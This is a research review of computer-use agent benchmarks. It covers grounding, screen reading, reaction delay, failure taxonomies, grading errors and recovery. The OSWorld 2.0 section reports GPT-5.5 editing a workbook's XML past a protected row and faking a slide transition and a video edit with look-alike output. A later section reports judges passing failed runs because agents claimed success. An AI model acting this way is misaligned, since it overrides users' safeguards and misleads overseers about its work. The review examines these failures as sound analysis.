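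The choice of tasks can also reverse the result. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* includes 45 phone tasks designed to suit commands, such as filtering a long list by several conditions. Every command-line agent beat every screen agent on these tasks, in about half as many steps. But the two groups used different models. The best command-line agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, completed only 68.9% of the tasks.

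### What agents do when they can choose

Agents often combine the graphical interface with code. In *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab and its collaborators measured how agents divide their effort on long tasks. The agents observed the computer through screenshots, but they could also open a terminal or run code in the browser. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs or files. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and about the same share on the graphical interface.

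Neither habit was clearly better. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 completed 13.9%, or 18.2% when it could send actions in batches. But GPT-5.5 scored zero on only 19% of the tasks, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7. The researchers treat these figures as descriptive because they come from one run per model and the models differ in ability. Newer models may work differently. Claude Opus 5 has since reached 44.33%, according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard.

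Steelman Labs claims that agents bypassed the intended method in most of these tasks. XLANG Lab and its collaborators found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of 216 runs. The XLANG Lab count may be narrower because it comes from an analysis of agents that forced their way past obstacles.

Avoiding the screen often does no harm, but sometimes it spoils the result. Both models bought a train ticket by sending a request straight to the website's API, and GPT-5.5 did very well on that task. On another task, which required adding approved purchases to a workbook, GPT-5.5 edited the XML, the structured text inside the file, and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. A spreadsheet program can block changes to a protected cell, but that protection doesn't stop an agent from editing the file directly.

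Another task required a Morph transition, which moves objects from their positions on one slide to their positions on the next. GPT-5.5 produced a series of rendered frames instead. In a video-editing task, it tried to match the target video's appearance and lost the timeline that an editor would need to make later changes. In both cases, it imitated the look of the result without building what the user had asked for.

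Opus 4.7 relied more on the screen but still failed these tasks. It preserved the workbook's structure but missed a colleague's approval. Its slides used approximate pictures instead of the Morph transition, and it rebuilt only part of the video timeline.

The workbook also shows a weakness in the poor-channel view. A program's interface hides some information, but it also enforces rules and supplies defaults. In *GUI vs. CLI*, some command-line agents created the right objects but gave them the wrong names or identifiers. The program would have filled in the correct ones for someone using its menus.

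### How much the interface explains

A rough way to measure how much the interface matters is to see how much of the gap between a model's performance and people's closes when the interface improves. The accessibility tree closed about a tenth of GPT-4V's gap on OSWorld in 2024. Combining APIs with browsing closed about 38% of GPT-4o's gap on WebArena, although the change of harness may have contributed. In 2025, extra tools closed about a fifth of o3's gap on OSWorld and a tenth of Claude Sonnet 4's.

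In 2024, the interface accounted for a substantial minority of failures on websites, especially those with good APIs, and probably a much smaller share on the desktop. These estimates cover only the interfaces researchers tried, and a better one might have helped more.

Changing the model made a far larger difference than changing the interface. With screenshots alone, Claude Fable 5 scored 81 points higher on OSWorld in 2026 than GPT-4V did in 2024. Even after a generous allowance for the repaired test and the higher step limit, that gain is several times the 7 points GPT-4V gained from the accessibility tree. The narrow access claim can't explain this, because the newer model had no better view of the screen.

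The interface may explain nearly all the errors that the best models at the end of 2026 still make on short office tasks, but only because they make so few. It explains much less on long tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 could use code and did so most of the time, but it still failed 87% of the tasks.

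## Seeing the screen and clicking in the right place

In 2024, the most common fault of computer-use agents was clicking in the wrong place. In the office study that Artificial Analysis published in December 2026, misreading values had replaced it. An agent has to find a control, read its contents and act before the screen changes. These are different abilities, and progress on them has been very uneven.

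### How a description becomes a pair of coordinates

Visual grounding is the step from an intention, such as "press Save", to the right spot on the screen. Many models do it by writing the coordinates as ordinary text. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of these models, UGround. It receives a screenshot and a question asking for the pixel coordinates of, say, the heart-shaped button below a shirt, and it answers with something like "(412, 366)". Nothing in this process checks that there is a heart at that position, so the model must have learned from examples which numbers go with which part of a picture.

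Web pages are an easy source of such examples because software can use a page's HTML to work out exactly where the browser draws each element. Gou and colleagues collected 10 million elements from 1.3 million screenshots, mostly of web pages. The descriptions identify an element by its appearance, position or function, since people refer to elements in all three ways.

Large screens are difficult for vision models, which can only take in images of limited size. UGround cuts a screenshot into at most 36 tiles of 224 by 224 pixels, which allows 1,344 by 1,344 pixels, and it shrinks anything larger. A 4K monitor is 3,840 pixels wide, so shrinking a screenshot to 1,344 pixels wide turns a 20-pixel toolbar icon into a 7-pixel one. A one-pixel error in the shrunken image becomes an error of about three pixels on the real screen.

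Some earlier models worked at only 448 by 448 pixels. At that resolution, a button that fills 0.07% of the screen covers about 140 pixels, or a square roughly 12 pixels wide. Vision models commonly divide an image into patches about 14 pixels wide, so the button and part of its surroundings can fall within a single patch.

UGround leaves planning to a general model such as GPT-4o, which chooses an action based on the screenshot and describes the target element. UGround then supplies the element's coordinates. This division of labour made sense in 2024 because general models were very bad at locating elements. On ScreenSpot, a test of single clicks on fairly simple screens, GPT-4o hit the target 18.3% of the time and UGround 73.3%.

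Even correct coordinates can produce a bad click if the harness, the software around the model, mishandles them. *Tactile* (2026) lists coordinate conversion, the wrong window having focus and an unresponsive application among the possible causes of a failed step. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes an agent whose harness always reports the screen size to the model as 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. If the real screen is 2,560 by 1,440, any model that aims for the centre will click 320 pixels too far left and 180 too high until the harness is corrected.

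### Supplying the right click from outside

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, tested how much better GPT-4V would do if a person helped it click in the right place. At each step the model looked at a web page and described its next action in words. Then either software turned that description into an action, or a person picked out the element the model evidently meant. On 90 tasks on live websites, GPT-4V completed 37.8% with the best automatic method and 51.1% with the person's help.

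The sufficiency score from the earlier discussion of experiments gives the share of failures that this help rescued:

S = (0.511 − 0.378) / (1 − 0.378) ≈ 0.21

Correct grounding eliminated about a fifth of the failures, but GPT-4V still failed nearly half the tasks. The difference was only 12 tasks, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The gap was bigger on longer tasks, which makes sense if one wrong click spoils the steps after it.

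The automatic method showed GPT-4V a list of elements from the page's HTML and asked it to choose one. The model never had to produce a coordinate, so this wasn't quite a test of aiming a mouse. The person could also understand a description too vague for a clicking model to follow.

Zheng and colleagues also tried drawing numbered boxes on the screenshot. On a smaller set of recorded tasks, GPT-4V got 14% to 24% of steps right with the boxes, 33% to 42% with the list, and 62% to 65% with the person. They examined 100 cases in which the model described the right action but named the wrong box. In 54 the target had no box and the model made one up, and in the other 46 it found the right element but gave the wrong label. GPT-4V evidently had trouble reading the screenshot even when it didn't have to estimate distances.

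Later researchers kept the same planning model and improved only the clicking model. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, GPT-4o completed 32.8% with the first version of UGround and 44.0% with a version built on a newer vision model. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, trained clicking models called Jedi on 4 million examples. They report that Jedi raised general models' scores on OSWorld from 5% to 27%. The 5% matches GPT-4o's score in the original OSWorld study, so the harness or the step limit may have changed as well as the clicking model.

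By the same formula, better clicking turned about 17% of the failures on AndroidWorld and 23% on OSWorld into successes. This is close to the 2024 result, although the tasks and methods were quite different. These figures may understate how often clicking went wrong, because a run with a second fault fails even with better clicking.

The Jedi result is some of the best evidence for the access view. Without further training, the planning model gained 22 points, about three times what GPT-4V had gained from the accessibility tree. But releasing this ability took more than an ordinary screen and mouse. It required a second model that had been trained on millions of examples to click. Even with Jedi, the agents failed 73% of the tasks.

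Since then, the leading general models, such as Claude Fable 5, have learned to do their own clicking.

### ScreenSpot-Pro

By early 2025 the best clicking models scored around 90% on the simple single-click tests, so researchers needed a harder one. For *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), people with at least five years' experience in programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB captured their own screens during normal work and marked the target elements. The test has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, and a model gets one right if the point it picks falls inside the marked box. The targets fill 0.07% of the screen on average, compared with 2.01% in the original ScreenSpot.

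The best model at first, the small OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%. Li and colleagues showed that much of the problem was resolution by giving the model a closer view of part of the screen. The simplest method crops the area around the model's first guess and asks again. In a more elaborate method, GPT-4o suggests where the control is likely to be, for instance that a "new" button is probably near "delete", and the search narrows to that area. Neither method involves retraining.

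*GUI-Spotlight* (2025) describes a model trained to zoom in repeatedly. *MHVF* (2026) collects results for many such methods, including a cropping system built on GPT-5.5. The table lists some of these scores alongside those OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra.

| Reported | Model | View of the screen | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B | Single view | 18.9% | Li and colleagues |
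| 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B | Second look around the first guess | 40.2% | *MHVF* |
| 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B with GPT-4o | Guided search | 48.1% | Li and colleagues |
| Oct 2025 | GUI-Spotlight, 7B | Repeated zooming | 52.8% | *GUI-Spotlight* |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No tools | 76.9% | OpenAI |
| Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | No tools | 87.3% | OpenAI |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | No tools | 92.7% | OpenAI |
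| Oct 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Successive cropping | 87.9% | *MHVF* |

The figure for Fable 5 comes from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. With 1,581 items, the margin of error on Astra's score from chance alone is only about 1.3 points either way, so Astra's lead over Fable 5 is probably real.

OS-Atlas's score more than doubled when it was given a second look at the screen. This fits the definition of latent ability, because the obstacle was a shrunken picture and removing that obstacle took no training. But closer looks helped less as models improved. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) tests a method that has a model look more closely at promising parts of the screen. The method added 25.2 points to Qwen2.5-VL's score and 13.9 to its successor Qwen3-VL's. With a single view, the newer model already scored 54.8%, twice the older one's 27.3%.

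Training and better underlying vision both contributed to the rest. When Gou and colleagues trained a newer vision model on the same data as the first UGround, its score on the original ScreenSpot rose from 73.3% to 86.3%, and the better starting model must have caused that gain. Training also carried over between kinds of software. The first UGround never saw a desktop screenshot in training, but it still found 82.5% of the text targets and 63.6% of the icons on desktop screens. After training on just 18,500 examples, GUI-Spotlight scored 11.9 points higher on ScreenSpot-Pro than the general model it was built from, although part of that gain may come from the zooming. OpenAI hasn't said how much of Astra's accuracy comes from training and how much from better underlying vision.

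The best models have therefore largely solved the problem of finding controls, and training and better vision contributed more to this than access did. Some models still miss many controls. Qwen3-VL finds only 14.1% of the icons in computer-aided design (CAD) programs without a closer look, and 40.6% with one. Recognizing some icons also depends more on knowledge than on vision. Gou and colleagues mention the two cartoon people that stand for the contact list in Outlook, which a model can detect without identifying what they mean.

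ScreenSpot-Pro also omits some of the skills that clicking requires. Xie and colleagues, who trained Jedi, objected that ScreenSpot-Pro's very high resolutions are rare in ordinary computing. Their own test, OSWorld-G, has 564 examples at normal screen sizes. Models did worst on fine adjustments, such as placing the text cursor between a word and the number after it. By September 2026, *GroundAnything* (2026) reported 81.2% on OSWorld-G.

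OSWorld-G also includes 54 instructions with no valid target, such as opening Firefox when the screen has no Firefox icon. In 2025 nearly every model gave coordinates anyway. An agent that does this will click on something else when its plan mistakenly calls for a target that isn't there.

Real use is harder still, because a task can take many clicks. If every click were as difficult as those in ScreenSpot-Pro, an agent with Astra's 92.7% would get ten in a row right only 47% of the time. Most buttons are much easier to click, and an agent can try again. Even so, *Are We There Yet?* (2026) found failures of grounding, planning and keeping to constraints when it tested agents on blind users' everyday desktop tasks.

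### Reading values and getting shapes right

In the office study, misread values persisted longer than misplaced clicks, partly because an agent can click anywhere inside a spreadsheet cell but has to get every digit right when it copies the number.

*Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) offers evidence that models that read screens tend to misread particular elements rather than make errors at random, so a model may misread the same element again on another attempt. The study addresses this by correcting the reading stage and leaving the part that chooses actions working from text. Code tools can let a model get data without reading it off the screen, but they don't help when a number exists only in a scanned receipt.

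The other weak point in the office study was following a drawn line, which is harder than pressing a button because the agent has to get a series of positions right.

Reproducing exact geometry is harder still. Task 103 in *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the agent an engineering drawing of a support bracket to rebuild in FreeCAD, a design program. In the run that XLANG Lab and its collaborators describe, the agent studied the side and top views and noted the holes and their diameters. It then wrote a Python script to build the part, compared the result with a reference picture and rewrote the script twice. After 202 steps, the bracket looked convincing but earned a partial score of 0.35. Most of the holes and the overall size were right, but the main cylinder's diameter and the U-shaped slots were wrong.

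The agent built the bracket with code, so mouse control can't explain the result. XLANG Lab and its collaborators attribute it to trouble connecting the drawing to the model. Agents read the dimensions but didn't keep track of which feature each one belonged to, and didn't check the finished shape against them. This is partly a problem of vision and partly one of memory and checking.

Tasks that need visual or spatial precision weren't unusually hard for every model. On the 45 tasks of this kind, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 51.2%, slightly above its average for the whole test, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.9%, about five points below its own average. Newer models have probably improved here, since OpenAI reports 95.9% for Astra on BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But BenchCAD is a different test, so a high score on it doesn't show that Astra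 could rebuild this bracket.

### Acting on an old picture

Task 052 in the same test looks much simpler. The user wants a suite at a hotel in Paris, but a pop-up offering $88 off covers the booking site and drifts around the screen. A person can close it easily. The agent takes a screenshot and correctly works out the coordinates of the Close button, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

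More reasoning makes the model's picture of the screen older, and XLANG Lab and its collaborators write that no amount of it can make up for this delay when the target keeps moving. But the delay doesn't always stop a model, because Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up in one run and reached the checkout.

Scores on the six tasks with constantly moving screens are hard to interpret for another reason. GPT-5.5 completed half of them, far above its overall rate of 13%. In one, a game where a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, it inserted a script into the page that read the picture and pressed the keys. This was resourceful, but it doesn't show whether the model could have reacted in time by itself.

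Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, isolated the effect of acting on an outdated picture of the screen. Their agent had to click a balloon moving steadily across the screen. It always succeeded when the screen paused while it responded. When the balloon kept moving at 4 to 16 pixels a second, every click aimed at its original position missed. With the same model and response time, success rose from 0% to 100% when software updated the click to the balloon's latest position just before sending it.

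They also tested the obvious alternative, running the model again on a new screenshot. The table shows the number of successes in 100 trials.

| What the balloon does | Keep the original click | Run the model again | Update the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Moves at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Jumps 96 pixels once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |

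At the slowest balloon speed shown, the agent succeeded with one look but failed when it looked again, because the balloon moved out of reach during the second round of thinking. Looking again worked only when the balloon had stopped.

An agent can also choose the right button but click it too late. In one of Chen and Wang's tests, the model took 5.3 seconds to respond to a notification that disappeared after four, so knowing the notification's latest position wouldn't have helped. OpenAI says Astra needs about 47% less time per task on OSWorld 2.0 than GPT-5.6 Sol, which should reduce failures of this kind.

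The balloon result is a very clear case of access releasing an ability, since the model already knew what to click. But the test was artificial, because the target was designed to move and the updating software was written for that task. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried a more general remedy for the delay between looking and acting, which they cite as averaging 6.5 seconds on OSWorld. They added a small second model that watches the screen continuously and can interrupt the agent's reasoning when a dialog appears, cancel a click whose target has gone, and end a pause once a page has loaded.

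On 49 web tasks with changing screens, the watcher raised a large agent's success rate from 39.5% to 44.2% without any change to the agent. On 100 ordinary OSWorld tasks, the success rate was similar with the watcher (68.0%) and without it (66.3%), but the watcher cut the time spent on everything except reasoning by a third. Outdated screenshots therefore seem to cause few failures in ordinary desktop work, where most windows don't change until someone clicks on them.

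Of the three abilities, reacting in time has improved the least so far, and mostly through changes to the harness. Those changes work best when only the target's position is out of date. In another of Chen and Wang's tests, a trading signal reverses while the agent is thinking, so the right action is now the opposite one. Moving the click can't fix that because the model has to decide again, and the signal may change again before it finishes.

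## Whether failed runs first go wrong in perception, planning or checking

In 2024, Xie and colleagues found inaccurate clicks in more than three quarters of the 550 failed OSWorld runs they examined. Those clicks may not have caused all of those failures, because an agent can correct a bad click or make one long after it has misunderstood the task. In 2026 several teams tried to work out what caused each failure. Their answers look very different, partly because they studied different agents and tasks, but mostly because they gave the same behaviour different names.

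### The first mistake the agent never undid

Most of these teams label a run by its first decisive mistake. For OS-RecoveryEval, their test of recovery from mistakes, Hu and colleagues define this as the first action that the agent doesn't undo and without which it could still have completed the task.

Suppose that in the earlier spreadsheet task, the agent clicks C8 instead of C7, types the number, never checks which cell it selected, misses the save dialog and reports success. The run contains one bad click and two missed checks, but under this rule it counts only as a clicking failure. If the agent instead notices the bad click, moves the number to C7 and then misses the save dialog, the run counts as a checking failure and the bad click isn't counted.

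The rule favours causes that come early in a run. An agent can check an action only after taking it, so a missed check is counted as the cause only if the agent hasn't already made a lasting mistake. Poor checking may therefore contribute to many more failures than its share suggests. Annotators also have to judge whether the agent could have succeeded without the mistake, which is hard in a run of 60 steps.

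### Failures that weren't failures

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues audited 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They checked whether each run had actually failed before looking for causes. Of the 150 runs, 57 came from OSWorld, and 23 or 24 came from each of WebArena, VisualWebArena, WorkArena and AssistantBench.

They judged 23 of the 150 marks (15.3%) to be wrong. In 16 of these runs the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result, and in the other seven the task was impossible. Five more runs were too unclear to judge. In one WebArena task, an agent correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts about books but was still marked as failing. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, one agent ran into a search engine error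 and then a test meant to block bots.

Dong and colleagues found no wrong marks among the 24 runs from WorkArena, which checks records in the business program ServiceNow, but five among the 23 from WebArena. These rates are rough because each benchmark had so few runs. Even the overall rate of wrong marks has a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. It also depends on the reviewer. When two AI models and two groups of people reviewed the same 104 runs, the share they considered wrongly marked ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

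Wrongly recorded failures lower an agent's score more when it fails often. If 15% of recorded failures are wrong, an agent that scores 40% should have scored about 49%, while one that scores 90% should have scored 91.5%. But that share is probably higher for strong agents, because they make fewer real mistakes while the number of broken tasks stays the same. Most of a very good agent's few remaining failures on an old benchmark may therefore come from faults in the benchmark.

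The audit covered only failures, so it can't show how often checkers pass bad work. Passing bad work seems to be the more common error when an AI model does the grading. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 27 models judged 1,019 runs that people had already labelled, and about two thirds of the models' errors were unfinished tasks accepted as complete. The best judge was right 89.7% of the time overall but only 69.7% on a harder subset, where marking every run as a failure would have been about as accurate.

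The model judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5% to 7%. A model judge can therefore often mark a failed run as successful because the agent reported success. A script that inspects the saved file avoids this problem, but it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form.

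### Twenty-seven clicks on the same button

That left Dong and colleagues with 122 real failures. They attributed 39.3% to checking and feedback, 35.2% to planning, and 13.9% to execution and grounding. The remaining 14 runs were ambiguous or didn't fit any of these groups. The agent's first mistake was choosing the wrong position or control on the screen in only nine of the 122 runs.

The most common cause, with 36 runs, was repeating an action that had no effect. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". The agent needed to notice that nothing was changing and try something else, and more accurate clicking wouldn't have helped it.

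But Dong and colleagues put another 20 runs with repeated behaviour under planning. They classify a failure as planning if the agent can't come up with an alternative, and as feedback (checking) if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that an action did nothing. An annotator has to infer which happened from the agent's actions and written reasoning, and each category's share of failures depends heavily on that judgement. If all 56 of these runs counted as planning failures, planning would make up 65% of the total and checking 10%. If they all counted as checking failures, checking would make up 56% and planning 19%.

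Annotators often disagree about such cases. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each labelled all 150 runs, and Dong and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two models reached 0.71 on whether a run had failed, but only 0.41 on why. If chance produced 25% agreement, a kappa of 0.41 would mean the models agreed about 56% of the time. They disagreed about the verdict or the cause in 74 of the 150 runs, and human reviewers settled those. Because the labels are this uncertain, the lead of checking over planning (48 runs to 43) is very weak evidence that runs go wrong first in checking more often.

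### What "perception" includes

Hu and colleagues analysed 619 failures by six models on tasks in a simulation of one person's computer, with email, banking and other applications. The runs averaged about 60 steps. They attributed 36.1% of the failures to perception, 23.5% to termination, 21.2% to planning and 19.1% to execution.

Hu and colleagues use "perception" very broadly, so their result may not contradict that of Dong and colleagues, who have no perception category. Misread or overlooked details, which most people would call perception errors, are only 5.8% of the failures. The rest of the category consists of actions that achieved nothing (12.6%), misjudging how much of the task was done (9.7%) and misjudging the state of a page or program (8.0%).

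In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, an agent called EvoCUA-32B tried to type a command, but the text never reached the terminal, which showed an empty prompt. The agent described the command as still running and waited 96 times, until it ran out of steps. Hu and colleagues call this a perception error. Dong and colleagues would probably have called it a feedback failure, like the 27 clicks.

Two of the other categories are also broader than they sound. "Termination" includes both stopping too soon (10.8%) and running out of steps (12.7%), which usually results from earlier trouble. "Execution" includes a run in which the agent had to create events in a shared web calendar but opened the computer's own Calendar program instead. The agent clicked accurately but chose the wrong icon. Only 6.0% of the failures began with the agent choosing the right target but missing it.

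*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) divides failures differently again. Its largest category in ordinary computer use is "linking", which means choosing a product, video or place that doesn't fit the request, or rejecting one that does. "Perception" here means misjudging what a video of the user's surroundings shows, so it doesn't cover misreading a web page.

The table matches these categories according to their definitions. The matches are approximate, and the percentages are shares of each study's real failures.

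| What went wrong | Dong and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread a detail on the screen | No separate category | Perception (5.8%) | No separate category | Perception |
| Chose the wrong position or control | Execution (7.4%) | Execution (13.3%) | State control | Action |
| Entered the wrong text or settings | Execution (4.9%) | Execution (5.8%) | State control | Action |
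| Got stuck, or acted without effect | Checking (29.5%) or planning (16.4%) | Perception (20.6%) or termination (12.7%) | State control | Unclear |
| Lost track of earlier work | Execution (1.6%) | Perception (9.7%) | Intent | Memory |
| Misunderstood the task or made something up | Planning (18.9%) | Planning (21.2%) | Intent or linking | Reasoning and planning |
| Stopped too soon or missed a final check | Checking (9.8%) | Termination (10.8%) | Verification | Unclear |

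When failures are grouped by behaviour, the first two studies are much closer than their headline figures suggest. In both, about a fifth of failures involved misunderstanding the task or making something up, and about a tenth involved stopping too soon or missing a final check. The largest group in both was failures where the agent got stuck or acted without effect, at 46% in one study and 33% in the other. Some of this similarity may be chance, since the studies used different agents and tasks, and a few categories could have gone in another group.

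### The choice of models

The mix of errors also varies with the model. Three smaller models produced 482 of Hu and colleagues' 619 failures, so the overall percentages mostly describe weaker agents. Hu and colleagues built 2,250 starting positions from these failures for their recovery tests. Execution errors accounted for 20.1% of the starting positions from the three smaller models, but only 9.7% of those from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3.

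Their selection of runs probably makes execution errors look rarer than they are. They included a model's runs on a task only if it failed all three attempts. If a model misclicked once and succeeded the other two times, they left that failure out. Misunderstandings are more likely than misclicks to recur in every attempt, so they are more likely to be counted.

Chen and colleagues' totals depend heavily on which models they tested. In their ordinary computer-use setting, agents followed written instructions on imitation versions of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. Linking errors caused 90.2% of the labelled failures across four models, but two of the weaker models, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-27B, made 67 of these 74 errors. The stronger GPT-6.1 Terra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had only 13 labelled failures between them. Seven were linking errors, and six were invalid actions or other trouble carrying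 out the task.

Chen and colleagues also tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained for computer use. All 199 of its labelled failures in this setting were "state control" errors, their category for invalid actions and trouble carrying out the task. Adding it to the other four models would lower the share of linking errors from 90% to 26% and raise the share of state control errors from 9% to 73%. They had a reasonable case for reporting it separately, but the example shows that a pooled percentage can depend mainly on which models a study includes.

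The four models failed about 130 of the ordinary tasks, but Chen and colleagues report a cause for only 82. If the remaining failures were harder to explain, their causes may well be different.

### The choice of tasks

Chen and colleagues kept the models, websites and final goals the same but changed how the agent learned what the user wanted. In one version, the agent received a written request that stated every requirement. In another, it watched video from the user's smart glasses while working, and the request or the scene could change partway through. For example, the user might ask for the tortillas in front of them when the camera shows only part of the packet.

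Average success across six models fell from 86.1% with written requests to 63.4% with live video. For the four models discussed above, perception and intent errors made up none of the labelled failures with written requests but 48% with live video. An intent error means settling on an unclear target or following an outdated request. The live-video tasks demanded more seeing and understanding; the models hadn't become worse at either.

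In both versions, the agent received an accessibility tree as well as a screenshot and could choose an element by its number. That probably prevented many misplaced clicks, so their rarity is weak evidence that these models can position a mouse pointer accurately.

Task length also affects where runs first go wrong. Misread values were the main error in Artificial Analysis' office study partly because its short, clearly specified tasks left the best models few chances to plan badly. In longer tasks, such as the workflows in OSWorld 2.0, an agent also has to keep track of constraints and information it found earlier.

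### Counting several faults, or none

Sun and colleagues let annotators give each failed run more than one cause, and the annotators tagged 86% of the failures with reasoning and planning errors. That figure is compatible with the 35% that Dong and colleagues attribute to planning, because a run that begins with a bad click and continues with a bad plan would count under planning in Sun's study and under execution in Dong's. Planning seems to go wrong at some point in most failed runs, but it goes wrong first in far fewer.

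Sun and colleagues also found that model judges spot planning failures more easily than perception or action failures, because planning mistakes appear in the agent's written thoughts, while a screenshot may be the only evidence that the agent misread a number. If models have the same weakness when they assign causes, they will attribute too many failures to planning. This is more of a concern for Chen and colleagues' study, where a model assigned nearly all the labels, than for Dong and colleagues' study, where people settled every disagreement.

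*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures where progress stops but does not assign causes. Its 305 tasks average 9.2 subgoals, each of which depends on the ones before it. A model judges whether each step moves the agent closer to a subgoal.

By this measure, the best models are good at clicking and some others are poor. For Claude Opus 4.8, 92.5% of clicks led to progress, compared with 86.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 41.9% for Kimi K3 and 39.0% for MiniMax M3. Wang and colleagues describe M3 trying to close a window and missing the X. A good OSWorld score evidently doesn't guarantee reliable clicking elsewhere. M3 scores 75.2% on OSWorld but only 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro, and 10.1% on the OSWorld-Pro tasks that use unfamiliar versions of Linux and its desktop.

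These percentages reflect more than aim, because an accurate click on the wrong button also makes no progress. The judge is also less reliable on single steps than on subgoals. It agreed with people 94.1% of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal. On whether a single step made progress, it scored 74.7 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with human labels, while a second person scored 94.1.

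The subgoals also give a rough idea of when runs break down. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed similar shares of tasks, 75.7% and 74.8%, but Opus 5 completed 85.6% of the subgoals and Sol 93.1%. If every task had the same number of subgoals, Opus 5 would have missed about 59% of the subgoals in its failed tasks and Sol about 27%. Opus 5 seems to fail before the halfway point on average, while Sol usually gets most of the way. Agents with similar scores may therefore need quite different improvements.

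### Missed clicks and stuck agents

Misplaced clicks don't explain most of the failures in these studies. Execution errors, which also include typing mistakes and badly chosen buttons, make up less than a fifth of the causes in both Dong and colleagues' audit and OS-RecoveryEval. Hu and colleagues' selection of runs may hide some of these errors, and a few models still click badly, but misplaced clicks could be the main cause only if the studies had missed a great many of them.

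This is a problem for the narrow access view that correct click targets would fix most failures. It is weaker evidence about the agents of 2024, because developers have since put much work into training models to click. As clicking improves, other faults account for a larger share of the remaining failures, even if those faults haven't become more common.

The studies don't support a fixed ranking of perception, planning and checking. Perception ranks first in OS-RecoveryEval only because the category includes ineffective actions and misjudged progress. Dong and colleagues count most repeated actions as checking failures, which is the only reason checking ranks first in their audit. The sceptics can fairly point out that many agents fail to respond to what is on the screen, but the labels don't show which ability those agents lack.

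Software might catch some of these failures without anyone identifying which ability was missing. Dong and colleagues suggest scanning each run for repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged, which requires no AI model. They haven't tested such a detector against human labels, and it would need to allow for slow pages, where an agent may be right to wait.

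## Noticing and repairing mistakes

An agent that types 4150 into cell C8 instead of C7 can still complete its spreadsheet task if it recovers in time. It has to detect that something is wrong, perhaps because C7 is still empty. Then it has to work out that the number went into C8. Finally, it has to enter 4150 in C7 and restore whatever C8 held before. If it forgets to restore C8, the user may lose a figure.

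Agents can fail at any of these stages, and the stage affects which view the failure supports. An agent that sees an empty C7 and carries on fits the sceptics' view. The access view better explains a failure in which the harness has discarded the screenshot that would have revealed the mistake. Two studies from late 2026 separate the stages by giving agents part of the answer and measuring how much it helps.

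### Restoring an earlier state

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) mainly studied the repair stage, using a test called ReTRACE. They collected runs in which an agent had completed a task on OSWorld or WindowsAgentArena, a similar test for Windows. They replayed each run's actions three times and kept only the runs that succeeded every time. Then they stopped each run partway through and had a copy of the same model take wrong actions on purpose, usually just one, but up to five in a harder version. The agent had a limited number of steps to undo the damage.

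A screenshot can't always show whether a repair succeeded, because a changed setting or file may not be visible. ReTRACE therefore replays the rest of the original run from the repaired state. The repair passes only if those actions complete the task again and the screen closely matches the original.

Suppose the original run had just selected C7 and was about to type 4150 and save. The deliberate mistake is to select C8 instead. If the agent reselects C7, the replayed keystrokes put the number in the right cell, but if it leaves C8 selected, the number goes in the wrong cell and the task fails.

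Agents rarely restored the earlier state when they carried on with their usual instructions. EvoCUA-32B, a model trained for computer use, did so less than 1% of the time on average. Bang and colleagues also tested telling the agents to go back and showing them a screenshot of the state to restore. In most versions, the agents also got a record of earlier steps. This help raised the success rate by an average of 17.86 points across the models and both operating systems.

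### How much of this ability is latent

Bang and colleagues conclude that current agents have a latent ability to recover, and they have a good case for the repair stage. An instruction, with no new training, was enough to get the models to make repairs they hadn't been making. But the agent also learned from the instruction that something was wrong and could see the correct state in the screenshot, so it had little left to do in the other two stages. The result therefore can't show a latent ability to notice mistakes.

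The unprompted rate probably also understates what agents can do. An agent trying to finish a task has no reason to stop at the earlier state. If it selects C7, types the number and saves the file, it has recovered in practice, but ReTRACE records a failure because the screen no longer matches the target.

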